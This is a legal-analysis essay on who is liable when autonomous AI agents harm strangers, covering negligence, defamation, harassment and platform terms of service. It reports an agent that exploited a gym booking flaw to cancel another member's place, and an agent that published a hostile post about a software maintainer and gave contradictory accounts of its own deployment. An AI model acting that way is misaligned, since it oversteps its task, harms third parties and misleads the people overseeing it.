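A reasonable person is not necessarily an expert, and two English cases show how much skill the courts expect. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder replaced a door handle, which came off in a visitor's hand and made him fall. The court expected the householder to have the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small domestic job, and found him not liable. It would have expected more of a professional working under contract. It added that some work is so specialised and so dangerous when done badly that an ordinary person is careless to attempt it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver had to meet the standard of a competent qualified driver, even though she was on her third lesson and doing her best.

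Running an agent can resemble either job, depending on its permissions. Letting an agent sort its operator's mail is like fitting the door handle. Letting it run commands and change records on other people's websites while its operator sleeps is closer to driving the learner's car, since strangers are exposed to it and can't tell that a beginner is in charge. Courts would probably not expect a hobbyist to build the traffic filter that a company's security team would, but they could expect a hobbyist to have read the framework's warnings and turned on approval for actions that can't be undone. A person who can't do that may be careless to grant such permissions at all.

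An operator with special knowledge is held to a higher standard of care. Herbosch proposes that the standard rise with how well informed the operator was, until in simple cases it comes close to liability without fault. Bird was head of AI at a technology company, so a court could expect more care from him than from a retired teacher who had followed an online tutorial.

Showing that other hobbyists take the same risks is a weak defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug companies supplied them. OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval is evidence of what people ordinarily do, but a court could still find it careless to run an agent that way.

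Herbosch divides the operator's task into choosing an agent suited to the job and supervising it. When nobody can check each step, the question becomes whether the operator acted reasonably in using the agent at all, and then in continuing to use it. MJ Rathbun's operator is easier to fault for continuing than for starting, because the agent ran for six days after the attack on Shambaugh. Herbosch would also relax the standard somewhat for dull, repetitive supervision, since people who see too many warnings stop reading them, which doctors call alert fatigue. Many careful people would make the mistake of approving the fortieth request of the day without reading it.

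### The Australian Signals Directorate's notice

Official advice can change what a court expects. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its notice on the gym case for individuals and families as well as organisations. The Directorate described the agent's behaviour as "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user wanted. It warned that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced limits and an agent's ability to exploit software flaws make this more likely.

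The notice tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access. It also recommends that a person review, approve and monitor what the agent does, particularly when it deals with outside services or other users, much as it did in the gym case.

The notice is advice, and ignoring it is not a breach in itself. Its main effect is that an Australian who gives an agent wide permissions today will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to exploit a flaw and harm a stranger. This applies even to a hobbyist who never read the notice, because the test is what a reasonable operator would have known, and the gym story was widely reported.

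It can't be used in the same way against Bird, whose agent acted in April. Courts judge conduct by what was known at the time, as the English Court of Appeal did in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), where a hospital had stored anaesthetic in glass containers with cracks that nobody then knew to look for. Earlier official warnings would not have reached someone like Bird either. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote its 24 July notice on agents for businesses and government, after a test in which OpenAI's models had accessed the AI platform Hugging Face. The best evidence against Bird is that his own agent had already told him it could get round the booking window.

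It is uncertain how far courts would follow the advice. "Low-risk" is vague, and a security agency has little reason to consider the benefits people give up by following it.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

American judges often weigh those benefits with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour after the man in charge had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether leaving it unattended was careless, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). A person is negligent for omitting the precaution if B is less than P × L.

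Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to compare B with only the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An operator is deciding whether to make her agent ask for her approval before it takes certain steps. It would ask ten times a week, and each answer would take her 30 seconds. That comes to 260 minutes a year, or $130 if her time is worth $30 an hour. She would catch 80% of the harmful steps and miss the rest through inattention.

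With read-only permissions, the agent can read websites but not change them. Its chance of harming a stranger is 0.1% a year, perhaps by loading pages so fast that a small site goes down, and the average loss is $500. With wider permissions, it can also make and alter bookings, and on a badly protected site it could alter other people's. The chance of harm rises to 10% a year. The average loss rises to $3,000 because the bookings include flights and medical appointments as well as gym classes.

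| | Read-only | Can act on strangers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm in a year | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average loss | $500 | $3,000 |
| Expected harm | $0.50 | $300 |
| Harm that approval would prevent | $0.40 | $240 |
| Cost of approval | $130 | $130 |
| Is approval due? | No | Yes |

A reasonable operator would have the agent ask for approval only before it changes something that belongs to someone else or that can't be restored. If it asked a hundred times a week, approval would cost $1,300 a year, far more than the harm it prevented, and alert fatigue would make the operator miss more harmful requests.

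The formula requires less than the Directorate does. Suppose the power to make bookings is worth $400 a year to the operator. Once approval has cut the expected harm to $60, giving up that power would cost her $400 to prevent $60 of harm, so the formula doesn't require it. Strangers bear the remaining $60, although they don't know the agent exists and can't protect themselves from it. This is one reason Herbosch thinks negligence may require too little of people who deploy agents.

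In a real case, nobody would know these probabilities. Aikido's test can't supply them, because the firm planted the flaw itself and there are no good figures for how many real booking sites have one. English and Australian courts weigh the same factors without applying the formula itself, and Victoria's Wrongs Act 1958 also requires courts to consider the social usefulness of the activity. For a defendant to be liable, the risk must be more than far-fetched. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club was not liable to a woman hit by a ball in the road, because balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years.

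### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

The claimant must next show that the harm would probably not have happened if the operator had taken care. This is easier to show in the gym case than in most. If the agent had asked Bird before cancelling a stranger's place, he would very likely have refused, since he asked it to put the person back as soon as he found out.

It is less clear what MJ Rathbun's operator would have done with a draft of the attack. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally. But claiming that they would have approved the post anyway would be a poor defence. The House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that defendants can't escape liability by showing that they would have gone on to commit another breach. If a reasonable person would have stopped the post, approving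 it would have been careless too.

Causation is harder to prove when the complaint is about how the operator set up the agent. Herbosch points out that even a well-made agent sometimes errs, so a careful setup might have led to the same harm. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agent with an ordinary personality file publishes an attack after 2% of rejections, and an agent with a combative file does so after 5%. The combative file would then account for three of every five attacks by the second agent, so it probably caused any particular one. If the ordinary agent's rate were 4%, the combative file would account for only one attack in five, and the claim would fail. On this reasoning, the carelessness must more than double the risk, although English courts are wary of relying on statistics alone.

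Unlike a human wrongdoer, an agent can be rerun to gather evidence. An expert can run it a hundred times with each file and count the attacks, much as Aikido did with its imitation booking site. This works only if the model is still available and somebody has kept the settings and logs. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models, which would make a fair test difficult.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) suggests dealing with doubtful causation by borrowing from American medical cases. When it is uncertain whether a doctor's carelessness caused a patient's loss, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that it did. If there was a 40% chance that carelessness caused a $10,000 loss, the victim would receive $4,000 instead of nothing. The highest courts in England and Australia have refused to do this for injured patients,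 so people harmed by agents there can't be sure of receiving such an award.

Several people's carelessness can cause the same harm. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists the gym among those who might be to blame, because its booking interface was open. In its notice, the Directorate likewise urges organisations that develop online services to authenticate their users properly. Under Victoria's rules, a careless defendant in a negligence claim over financial loss or damaged property generally pays only their own share. Bird could therefore ask a court to assign much of the responsibility to whoever built a booking system that let any member cancel another's place.

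### Foreseeing the kind of harm or the act itself

Herbosch's strongest claim is that an unpredictable agent's harms can still be foreseeable, because only the category of harm has to be foreseen. This assumes that today's agents are "weak" AI that does specific tasks. A diagnostic tool will sometimes misread a scan and a self-driving car will sometimes hit something, so the categories are easy to list. Herbosch accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous. An OpenClaw agent with a command line and a dozen accounts can already cause too many kinds of harm to list so easily.

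The objection is that a judge can then reach either result by defining the category broadly or narrowly. A category as broad as "the agent breaks some rule and somebody suffers" makes every harm foreseeable, so the requirement excludes nothing, while categories as narrow as "the agent tests an unprotected cancellation function on the first person in a queue" would make no harm foreseeable.

Courts faced this difficulty before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords found for the boy. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the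 Court of Appeal treated an eruption caused by an unknown chemical reaction as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. Both claimants suffered burns, so the results depended on how the judges described the accidents.

A better way to choose the description is to ask what made the conduct careless. The *Restatement* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. If an operator should have required approval because the agent might change other people's records, then any such change is within the risk, whatever method the agent used, but a harm that approval was not meant to prevent is outside it.

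In the gym case, this test separates Bird's two requests. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the original request to book a class "innocuous", and few people in April 2026 would have expected it to end in an exploit. By the time Bird asked about the waitlist, he knew that the agent would look for ways around the gym's rules. The class was full, so he could move up only if somebody else left or moved down, which made harm to another member close to part of the goal. He had also asked whether a move was possible, and software that can act may well find out by trying. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent telling him "I tested this". A court could reasonably find the cancellation foreseeable and the second request careless, since Bird could have told the agent to report back before changing anything.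 He later called the episode "a warning signal to use it responsibly", but the agent's handling of the booking window had already given him one.

The matplotlib case is harder to decide. Few people in February would have predicted that an agent would research a volunteer's past work in order to attack him. But the risk is more naturally described as a hostile post about somebody who had rejected the agent's work, and the operator had invited one by giving the agent a combative personality file, a public blog and an instruction not to ask before responding. However, the file also contained a rule against obnoxious behaviour, and there were few earlier incidents to learn from. A court could therefore find that the first post was foreseeable or that it was not. The claim would be much stronger for a second post published during the six days after the operator knew of the first.

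### Losses that negligence law leaves with the victim

Bird was arguably careless and his carelessness caused a foreseeable harm, but the member who lost the place would almost certainly fail in court. A place on a waitlist is not property in the ordinary sense, and missing a class is an inconvenience. At most, the member lost some money, which would be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to the claimant's person or property.

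*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how strictly English law applies the distinction. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable, and a nearby factory had no electricity for over 14 hours. Metal in its furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost £400 in profit on that metal. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four further batches that it couldn't process. The Court of Appeal awarded the first two sums, because they followed from physical damage to the metal. It refused the third, although the same mistake had caused that loss and the loss was just as foreseeable.

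Judges have several reasons for the rule. One careless act can cost thousands of people money, so liability could be far out of proportion to the fault. Businesses can insure against interruptions or deal with them in contracts. People also often cause each other financial loss by lawful means, such as opening a better shop across the road. The first reason applies with some force to agents, which can repeat a mistake on hundreds of accounts overnight. The second is less convincing when the loss falls on a private person who has never heard of the agent.

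The main English exception applies when a defendant has assumed responsibility towards the claimant, as a bank does when it vouches for a customer's finances to someone who will rely on its word. Air Canada owed its customer a similar duty. A hobbyist whose agent interferes with a stranger's booking has made no such commitment to that stranger.

In American law too, the *Restatement* recognises no general duty to avoid causing economic loss by accident, but the exceptions vary by state. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical leak at a nearby rail yard forced it out of its terminal. The court thought it enough that the defendants had particular reason to foresee harm to an identifiable group that included the airline. California has allowed some claims where the defendant's work was closely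 tied to the claimant's business, but in 2019 its Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak.

Australia is also more open to such claims than England. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and quarantine rules then stopped neighbouring growers from selling their potatoes in Western Australia. The High Court held that the company owed the growers a duty, partly because it could have identified them in advance and they had no way to protect themselves. The people ahead of Bird on the waitlist are also identifiable in advance and have no way to protect themselves.

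Suppose an agent cancels a stranger's stall at a trade fair, and she loses $10,000 in sales. On the same evidence of carelessness, she would have a reasonable case in Melbourne or Newark and a poor one in London. If the agent had cancelled her hospital appointment and she had become seriously ill, she could claim in all three places for the illness and the earnings she lost because of it. Deleted files fall between these two cases, because courts could treat them as damaged property or as lost information with only a financial value.

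The rule also means that the Hand formula can overstate an operator's legal exposure. The $3,000 average loss in the example above included missed flights, which an English court would probably not compensate. The operator in that example could therefore ignore a precaution that was plainly worth taking and owe no damages.

Shambaugh would face a different obstacle, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and many American states add further limits. Negligence law also does little to protect reputation. In *Sullivan v Moody* (2001), Australia's High Court rejected negligence claims by fathers whom investigators had wrongly suspected of abusing their children, partly because such claims would upset the balance that defamation law strikes between reputation and free speech. A court would probably make Shambaugh rely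 on defamation law instead of negligence, however careless the operator had been.

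## When the agent publishes: defamation and harassment

Defamation law protects people against statements that damage their reputation. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) explains that claimants in England must show that the statement refers to them, that it reached someone else and that it caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. They don't have to prove that it is false or that anyone was careless. The defendant must prove that it is true or establish another defence. American claimants usually have to prove that the statement is false and that the defendant was at fault.

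When an agent writes a post, it is difficult to establish two of these elements, who published the statement and their degree of fault. Human authors know what they have written, but an operator may never have read the agent's post, and nobody can sue the software that wrote it.

Blame was much easier to assign for an error in the press coverage of the matplotlib case. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the attack on Shambaugh that included quotations an AI tool had invented. Shambaugh recounts on The Shamblog that Ars Technica admitted the error and the reporter took responsibility. It was obvious whom to blame because a person had written the article with an AI tool and a company had published it under its own name.

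### Who published the post

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce changed its approach to this question between its draft and final statements. According to Mishcon de Reya, the draft distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who spread other people's material and have some statutory protection. The Taskforce wasn't sure which of these the creator of an autonomous AI would be. MJ Rathbun's operator would have been just as hard to classify. If the agent acted alone, the operator neither wrote the post nor spread another person's words, since no person wrote it.

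Under the final statement, people are publishers if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The Taskforce thought this more likely if they reviewed the AI's output before publication, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Slaughter and May comments that liability for "robo-journalism" seems straightforward, but the publisher may be harder to identify in other cases.

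A hobbyist's agent is one of the harder cases. MJ Rathbun's operator says they didn't review the post, and they weren't running a business. But they told the agent to set up a public website and blog on it often. An English court would probably treat that as authorising the posts, much as a newspaper's owner is liable for articles they have never read. The operator could answer that they authorised a blog about fixing software, not attacks on volunteers.

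Australian law is less favourable to operators. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), the High Court held that media companies had published the comments strangers left on their Facebook pages, because the companies had encouraged and facilitated commenting. They were publishers even if they did not know what the comments contained. An operator who tells an agent to fill a blog has arguably done more to bring about publication than those companies.

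English statutes protect some people who help to spread a statement they didn't write. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that it is unclear how these defences apply to AI-generated text. The defence in section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 requires, among other things, that the defendant took reasonable care. Someone who let an agent publish posts about named people without reading them would find that hard to show. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a website operator who didn't post the statement. That defence relies on putting the complainant in touch with the "poster", and it is doubtful that an agent can be one.

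### Fault in American law

Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person suing over a matter of public concern must prove that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. Public officials and public figures must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness here means actually having serious doubts about the statement's truth. This standard, from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), is called "actual malice", though it has nothing to do with spite.

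An operator who never read a post can't have doubted it, so a public figure suing for defamation would usually lose unless the operator had deliberately avoided the truth. A private person would have a better case, because language models are well known for inventing facts and it is arguably careless to let one publish unchecked claims about a named individual.

Shambaugh is probably a private person for this purpose. The operator could argue that Shambaugh had become a public figure within the debate about AI contributions to open-source software. But he was not well known before the attack, and in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the Supreme Court held that defendants can't create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure.

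Courts have decided few cases about AI-generated defamation, and most of the defendants were companies. In the best-known American case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the Georgia court had three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't proved fault, and he had no damages to recover.

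The ruling would give an operator only limited help. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon established that the claim was false, but a blog's readers may see no such warning and may not find out that a claim is false. OpenAI could also show that it had worked to reduce errors, which an operator who checks nothing can't show.

The law firm Benesch describes American courts as reluctant to expand liability in these cases. But more recently, in July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his claim that Google's chatbot had falsely linked him to sexual assault and white supremacism (Claims Journal, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a theory for proving actual malice in that case, which relies on statements the chatbot allegedly made implicating Google. MJ Rathbun's conduct is a reason to distrust such evidence,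 because the agent claimed in one comment both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

The ruling closest to an operator's situation comes from China. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that an individual had shared an AI-generated video about a livestreaming company. The court held that people who use AI tools must verify what they publish, and ordered a public apology and compensation. But that defendant chose to share the video, while MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not choose to publish the agent's post.

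German courts have held companies liable for what their AI systems publish. *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (OECD, 2026) reports that a Hamburg court ruled against the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, after Grok falsely claimed in public that an association received government money. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a Munich ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court considered "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google said it would appeal. The Munich reasoning doesn't easily apply to hobbyists, since they have no business for an agent to express, but the Hamburg ruling might, since an agent's blog is just as public.

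### Section 230 and the operator's own agent

Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", which is why people rarely sue websites over what visitors post. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, could probably rely on it. The protection extends to individuals. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article.

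The operator would need to show that "another" content provider supplied the words. The statute defines a content provider as a person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. An agent is almost certainly neither, so the operator would have to name the company whose model produced the text. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says that section 230 may not protect an AI company from claims over its own product, because the company in effect becomes the speaker. An operator could argue that they only posted that company's speech.

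The argument probably fails for MJ Rathbun's operator. Two parties can be responsible for the same content, and this operator supplied the blog, the instruction to write on it and at least part of the personality file. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a website that had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. An operator could more plausibly deny contributing to a falsehood if the personality file was bland and the agent invented a crime while summarising the news. Even then, a court might object that the model's provider had only returned text to a customer's software and had never offered it for publication.

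### Opinion and false statements of fact

A defamation claim fails unless the post contained a defamatory statement of fact. Insults and judgments are mostly protected, especially when readers can see the facts behind them. But in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that labeling a statement as opinion does not automatically protect it. For example, "In my opinion, he takes bribes" still implies a fact that a court can check.

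Much of the attack on Shambaugh looks like opinion. The agent called him a hypocrite and cited speed improvements of his own that had been accepted, so readers could look at those and disagree. Its remarks about his ego and insecurity were guesses about a stranger's mind, and most readers would take them that way.

Some of the agent's claims were more factual. Sumsub (2026), an identity-verification company, quotes the opening of the post, where the agent said Shambaugh had closed its submission because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome, and "Not because the code was bad." According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, Shambaugh says the code fell below the project's standard and he would have rejected it whoever wrote it. But he had told the agent that the task was for human contributors, so its account of his reason was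 at least partly true. He also says the agent's posts included obvious invented facts. To be defamatory, each would have to be damaging as well as false, and an invented detail about a software update probably isn't damaging.

In English law, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. A different rule applies when another person made the statement, but an agent isn't a person. Operators who insist that they never read their agent's post therefore come close to admitting that they didn't hold the opinion it expressed.

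Shambaugh would also have to prove harm. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, which suggests that the post persuaded some readers. But Shambaugh began drafting his own account on the day the attack appeared, and he believes it has protected his reputation so far. If he is right, serious harm would be harder to prove in England, and any damages in the United States would probably be lower. A court might well find that the post was not defamatory, although Shambaugh and the press often call it that.

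### From the personality file to leaving the post online

Suppose, though, that one of the false statements was defamatory. The operator's legal position gets worse at each stage of the story.

In the first stage, the operator wrote the personality file, or at least kept it. Configuring software is not itself defamation. The file is some evidence that the operator authorised hostile posts, though its rule against being an asshole suggests otherwise. It is also weaker evidence of fault than it first appears, because fault in American defamation law concerns whether a statement is true, and an instruction to have strong opinions makes posts harsher but not necessarily less accurate.

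The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" is more damaging because it removed the step where a person would have seen the agent's words. An English court could treat the instruction as authorising whatever the agent replied, and an American jury could treat it as negligence. The operator would point out that they usually said this about GitHub comments, whereas the attack was a separate blog post.

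By the operator's own account on The Shamblog, the agent told them about negative feedback after it posted a link to its blog. They don't say when they first read the attack. Hearing about criticism isn't the same as knowing what the post said, but it gave them good reason to read it.

The operator's position is weakest if they leave the post online after learning of it, because they can no longer claim ignorance. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), someone put up an anonymous verse on the wall of an English golf club, implying that a member had told the police about the club's illegal gambling machines. The Court of Appeal held that people who controlled the wall and left the verse there could be its publishers. The member still lost, because it isn't defamatory to say that someone reported a crime. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court similarly held that a jury could find a tavern's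 owners liable for a message on the toilet wall about a woman, because the bartender had been slow to remove it after her husband complained.

MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the agent's blog, the equivalent of the wall. Shambaugh notes that the operator showed they could upload to the blog by publishing their own statement there, so they could presumably have deleted the attack too. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the Taskforce thought even a model's developer might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. An operator with access to the blog has far more of that ability than a developer does.

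Lawyers might also call this ratification, which means approving an act already done on one's behalf, so that it counts as authorised from the start. It requires knowledge of the important facts and some sign of approval. Ratification doesn't fit well here, since it normally involves a second person whose act can be approved. There is also little sign of approval, since "You should act more professional" is a mild rebuke and the operator later offered Shambaugh an apology, though only "if" the experiment had harmed him. Continued publication is a better basis for a claim because it depends on the operator's own failure to remove the post. Ratification would be more persuasive if the operator had praised the attack or shared it with friends.

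The last stage is less decisive in the United States. American courts generally judge fault at the time of publication, and in *Sullivan* the Supreme Court did not accept a newspaper's refusal to retract as adequate proof of actual malice. Leaving a page online usually doesn't count as publishing it again. Shambaugh would have to rely on the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* that people are liable if they intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove defamatory matter under their control. Courts have seldom applied that rule to websites, partly because section 230 usually protects whoever hosts other people's posts.

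The attack stayed up after the agent apologised, which Shambaugh thinks suggests that no operator was present. If so, the agent is more likely to have acted alone, but the operator is also less likely to have known about the post in those first days. The operator's failure to act is much harder to excuse after the story spread widely.

### Why harassment law fits badly

Harassment law mostly deals with people who target someone repeatedly. The main English statute, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means conduct on at least two occasions. It covers people who ought to have known that their conduct amounted to harassment, so it doesn't always require intent. The American federal stalking statute requires both a course of conduct and an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate.

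MJ Rathbun published one main attack, posted a link to it and later apologised. A prosecutor could try to count the related posts separately, but would still have to connect them to the operator's state of mind. Chris Boyd's agent clearly acted repeatedly, sending more than 500 messages, but nobody intended to harass anyone.

Criminal libel is unlikely to fill the gap. A speaker in the Hoover Institution's *When Words Become Legal Weapons* says libel remains a crime in about ten American states, with perhaps 20 or 30 prosecutions a year nationwide. Harassment law is more useful when an operator instructs an agent to do harm, for example by ordering it to publish a new attack every day.

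### Finding an anonymous operator

Shambaugh could not have served a claim on MJ Rathbun's operator because he didn't know who they were. He found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A court could have helped him identify the operator.

In the United States, he could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena information from GitHub. The Constitution protects anonymous speech, so many states require more than an accusation. Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey decision that other courts have followed, the claimant must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Claimants generally don't have to prove actual malice at this stage, because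 they can hardly show what an unknown person was thinking.

The weakness of Shambaugh's claim would hurt him most here. If the judge thought the post was only opinion, the operator would stay anonymous and the case would end.

An English court can order someone who has become mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. This is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1974 patent case. The applicant must have an arguable case and need the information to pursue it, and normally pays the costs of whoever provides it. GitHub is an American company, so an English claimant might have to ask an American court for help.

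A successful order might produce only an email address and the IP addresses from which someone had used the account. If the IP addresses led to a rented cloud machine, Shambaugh would need a second order against the cloud company, whose billing records might contain a name. The model providers probably have payment details too, but Shambaugh doesn't know which providers the operator used.

Each step takes time and money. In England and many American states, a claimant has one year from publication to sue, so a claim over the February 2026 post would expire in February 2027. Companies may delete their connection records sooner. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, but he would need a separate request to preserve the private data behind it.

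## What platform and provider terms put on the operator

Shambaugh would need a court's help to find out who ran MJ Rathbun, but GitHub could have closed the agent's account the same day under its terms of service, without knowing the operator's name. Terms of service are the contract people accept when they open an account. An operator usually has one with the model provider and one with each website the agent logs in to. Courts are still working out who is responsible for an agent's acts, but these contracts mostly assign that responsibility to the operator.

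### Model providers

The most direct wording is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November. People who use its agentic features are responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf", including purchases. They must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and writes. They must also monitor their accounts and report errors promptly. An operator who told such an agent "you respond, dont ask me", as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would struggle to show they had provided this oversight.

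Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes users responsible for all "Actions" Claude performs on their behalf, such as operating software. This responsibility doesn't depend on what the user knew or intended. If these terms covered Bird, he would answer to Anthropic for the cancellation at the gym even though he probably committed no crime. The terms also warn that Actions may not "operate as you intended", and users agree not to rely on them without checking. Users don't have to approve each Action in advance.

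The two companies differ on who must give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including their legal fees. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require one only from businesses and organisations. Anthropic also requires one from individuals, for any claim related to their use of its services or to Claude's Actions. If a stranger sued Anthropic over something a subscriber's agent did, and the company spent $30,000 on lawyers and settled for $10,000, it could ask the subscriber for the full $40,000. A subscriber with a claim against Anthropic could recover at most $100 or what she had paid in the previous six months, whichever was more. On a plan costing $20 a month, that would be $120. OpenAI's limit works the same way but counts twelve months of payments.

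Courts may not enforce all of these terms. Both companies limit these clauses to what the law permits, and British and Australian courts can disregard unfair terms in standard consumer contracts. They could well find an unlimited indemnity from a private individual unfair. Anthropic would also gain little by pursuing a hobbyist who can't pay. But consumers are unlikely to find much better terms from other providers. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties of loyalty and care towards users, surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products and found that all of them left the risk with the user, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference.

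Many OpenClaw operators connect the framework to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the customer and lets a program use the model directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for API use, so OpenAI's exemption of individuals from the indemnity may not cover a hobbyist with a key. Anthropic bans automated access to its consumer services without a key unless it has explicitly allowed it, so someone who runs OpenClaw through an ordinary subscription could break the terms even if the agent does nothing harmful.

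### Services where agents have accounts

The version of GitHub's *Terms of Service* in effect since April 2026 allows only humans to create accounts, but a human may set up a "machine account" for software to use. The person who creates it accepts the terms on its behalf and is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions", even if other people also give it instructions. Each person may have one free machine account. GitHub doesn't require anyone to review what the machine posts.

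Under these terms, an operator is responsible to GitHub for an attack like the one on Shambaugh whether they ordered it or never saw it. They must also indemnify GitHub against claims arising from their use of the site, and they can lose the account "with or without cause, with or without notice". But GitHub requires only a valid email address for a free account, so it may not know who the responsible human is.

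Moltbook, the social network for agents, adopted a similar rule in March 2026, a few days after Meta bought it, according to Digital Today. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* (2026) quotes the new terms, which make users "solely responsible for your AI agents and any actions or omissions". Moltbook's stated reason is that agents are not themselves legally eligible to use the service. That reason alone wouldn't make the operator liable, but users agree to take responsibility when they accept the terms.

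### Marketplaces

Marketplaces focus more on whether agents may enter at all. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) has a section on agents, which it defines as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must identify itself in every request. It must not imitate human typing or get past CAPTCHAs, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It may not enter if Amazon has told it to stay away. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that Amazon kept this section when it revised the conditions on 14 August 2026.

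An ordinary browser doesn't disclose that an agent is controlling it. If a hobbyist lets OpenClaw shop on Amazon through one, each page it opens probably puts the hobbyist in breach of Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves. Customers accept responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account", and Amazon can cancel their orders or close their accounts at its discretion. Amazon doesn't require a human to approve purchases, and it asks customers to indemnify it only for content they post, such as reviews.

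eBay does mention human review. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents* reports that from 20 February 2026 its terms forbid various automated tools without its permission. The list includes "LLM-driven bots" and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* paraphrases this as a ban on tools that order without review, which suggests that an agent is acceptable if its operator confirms each purchase. But the wording PYMNTS quotes lists bots separately, so eBay could also exclude an agent whose operator approves everything. The safe course is to ask eBay first, much as Wikipedia expects of people who run bots.

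The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* left marketplaces free to sue over breaches of such rules, as Cooley notes, but it is uncertain whether they would win. Before the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity, Cooley asked in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) whether a website's terms should override a customer's decision to let an agent use the customer's own account. Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy, thinks it would be bad if websites used contractual restrictions more aggressively.

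Courts may take a long time to settle this. Amazon's August revision sends most disputes with customers to individual arbitration, which is private and, as PPC Land points out, sets no precedent. Amazon is also much more likely to close an account than to seek substantial damages, because it would have to prove a loss, and one shopper's agent costs it little beyond the revenue from unseen advertisements.

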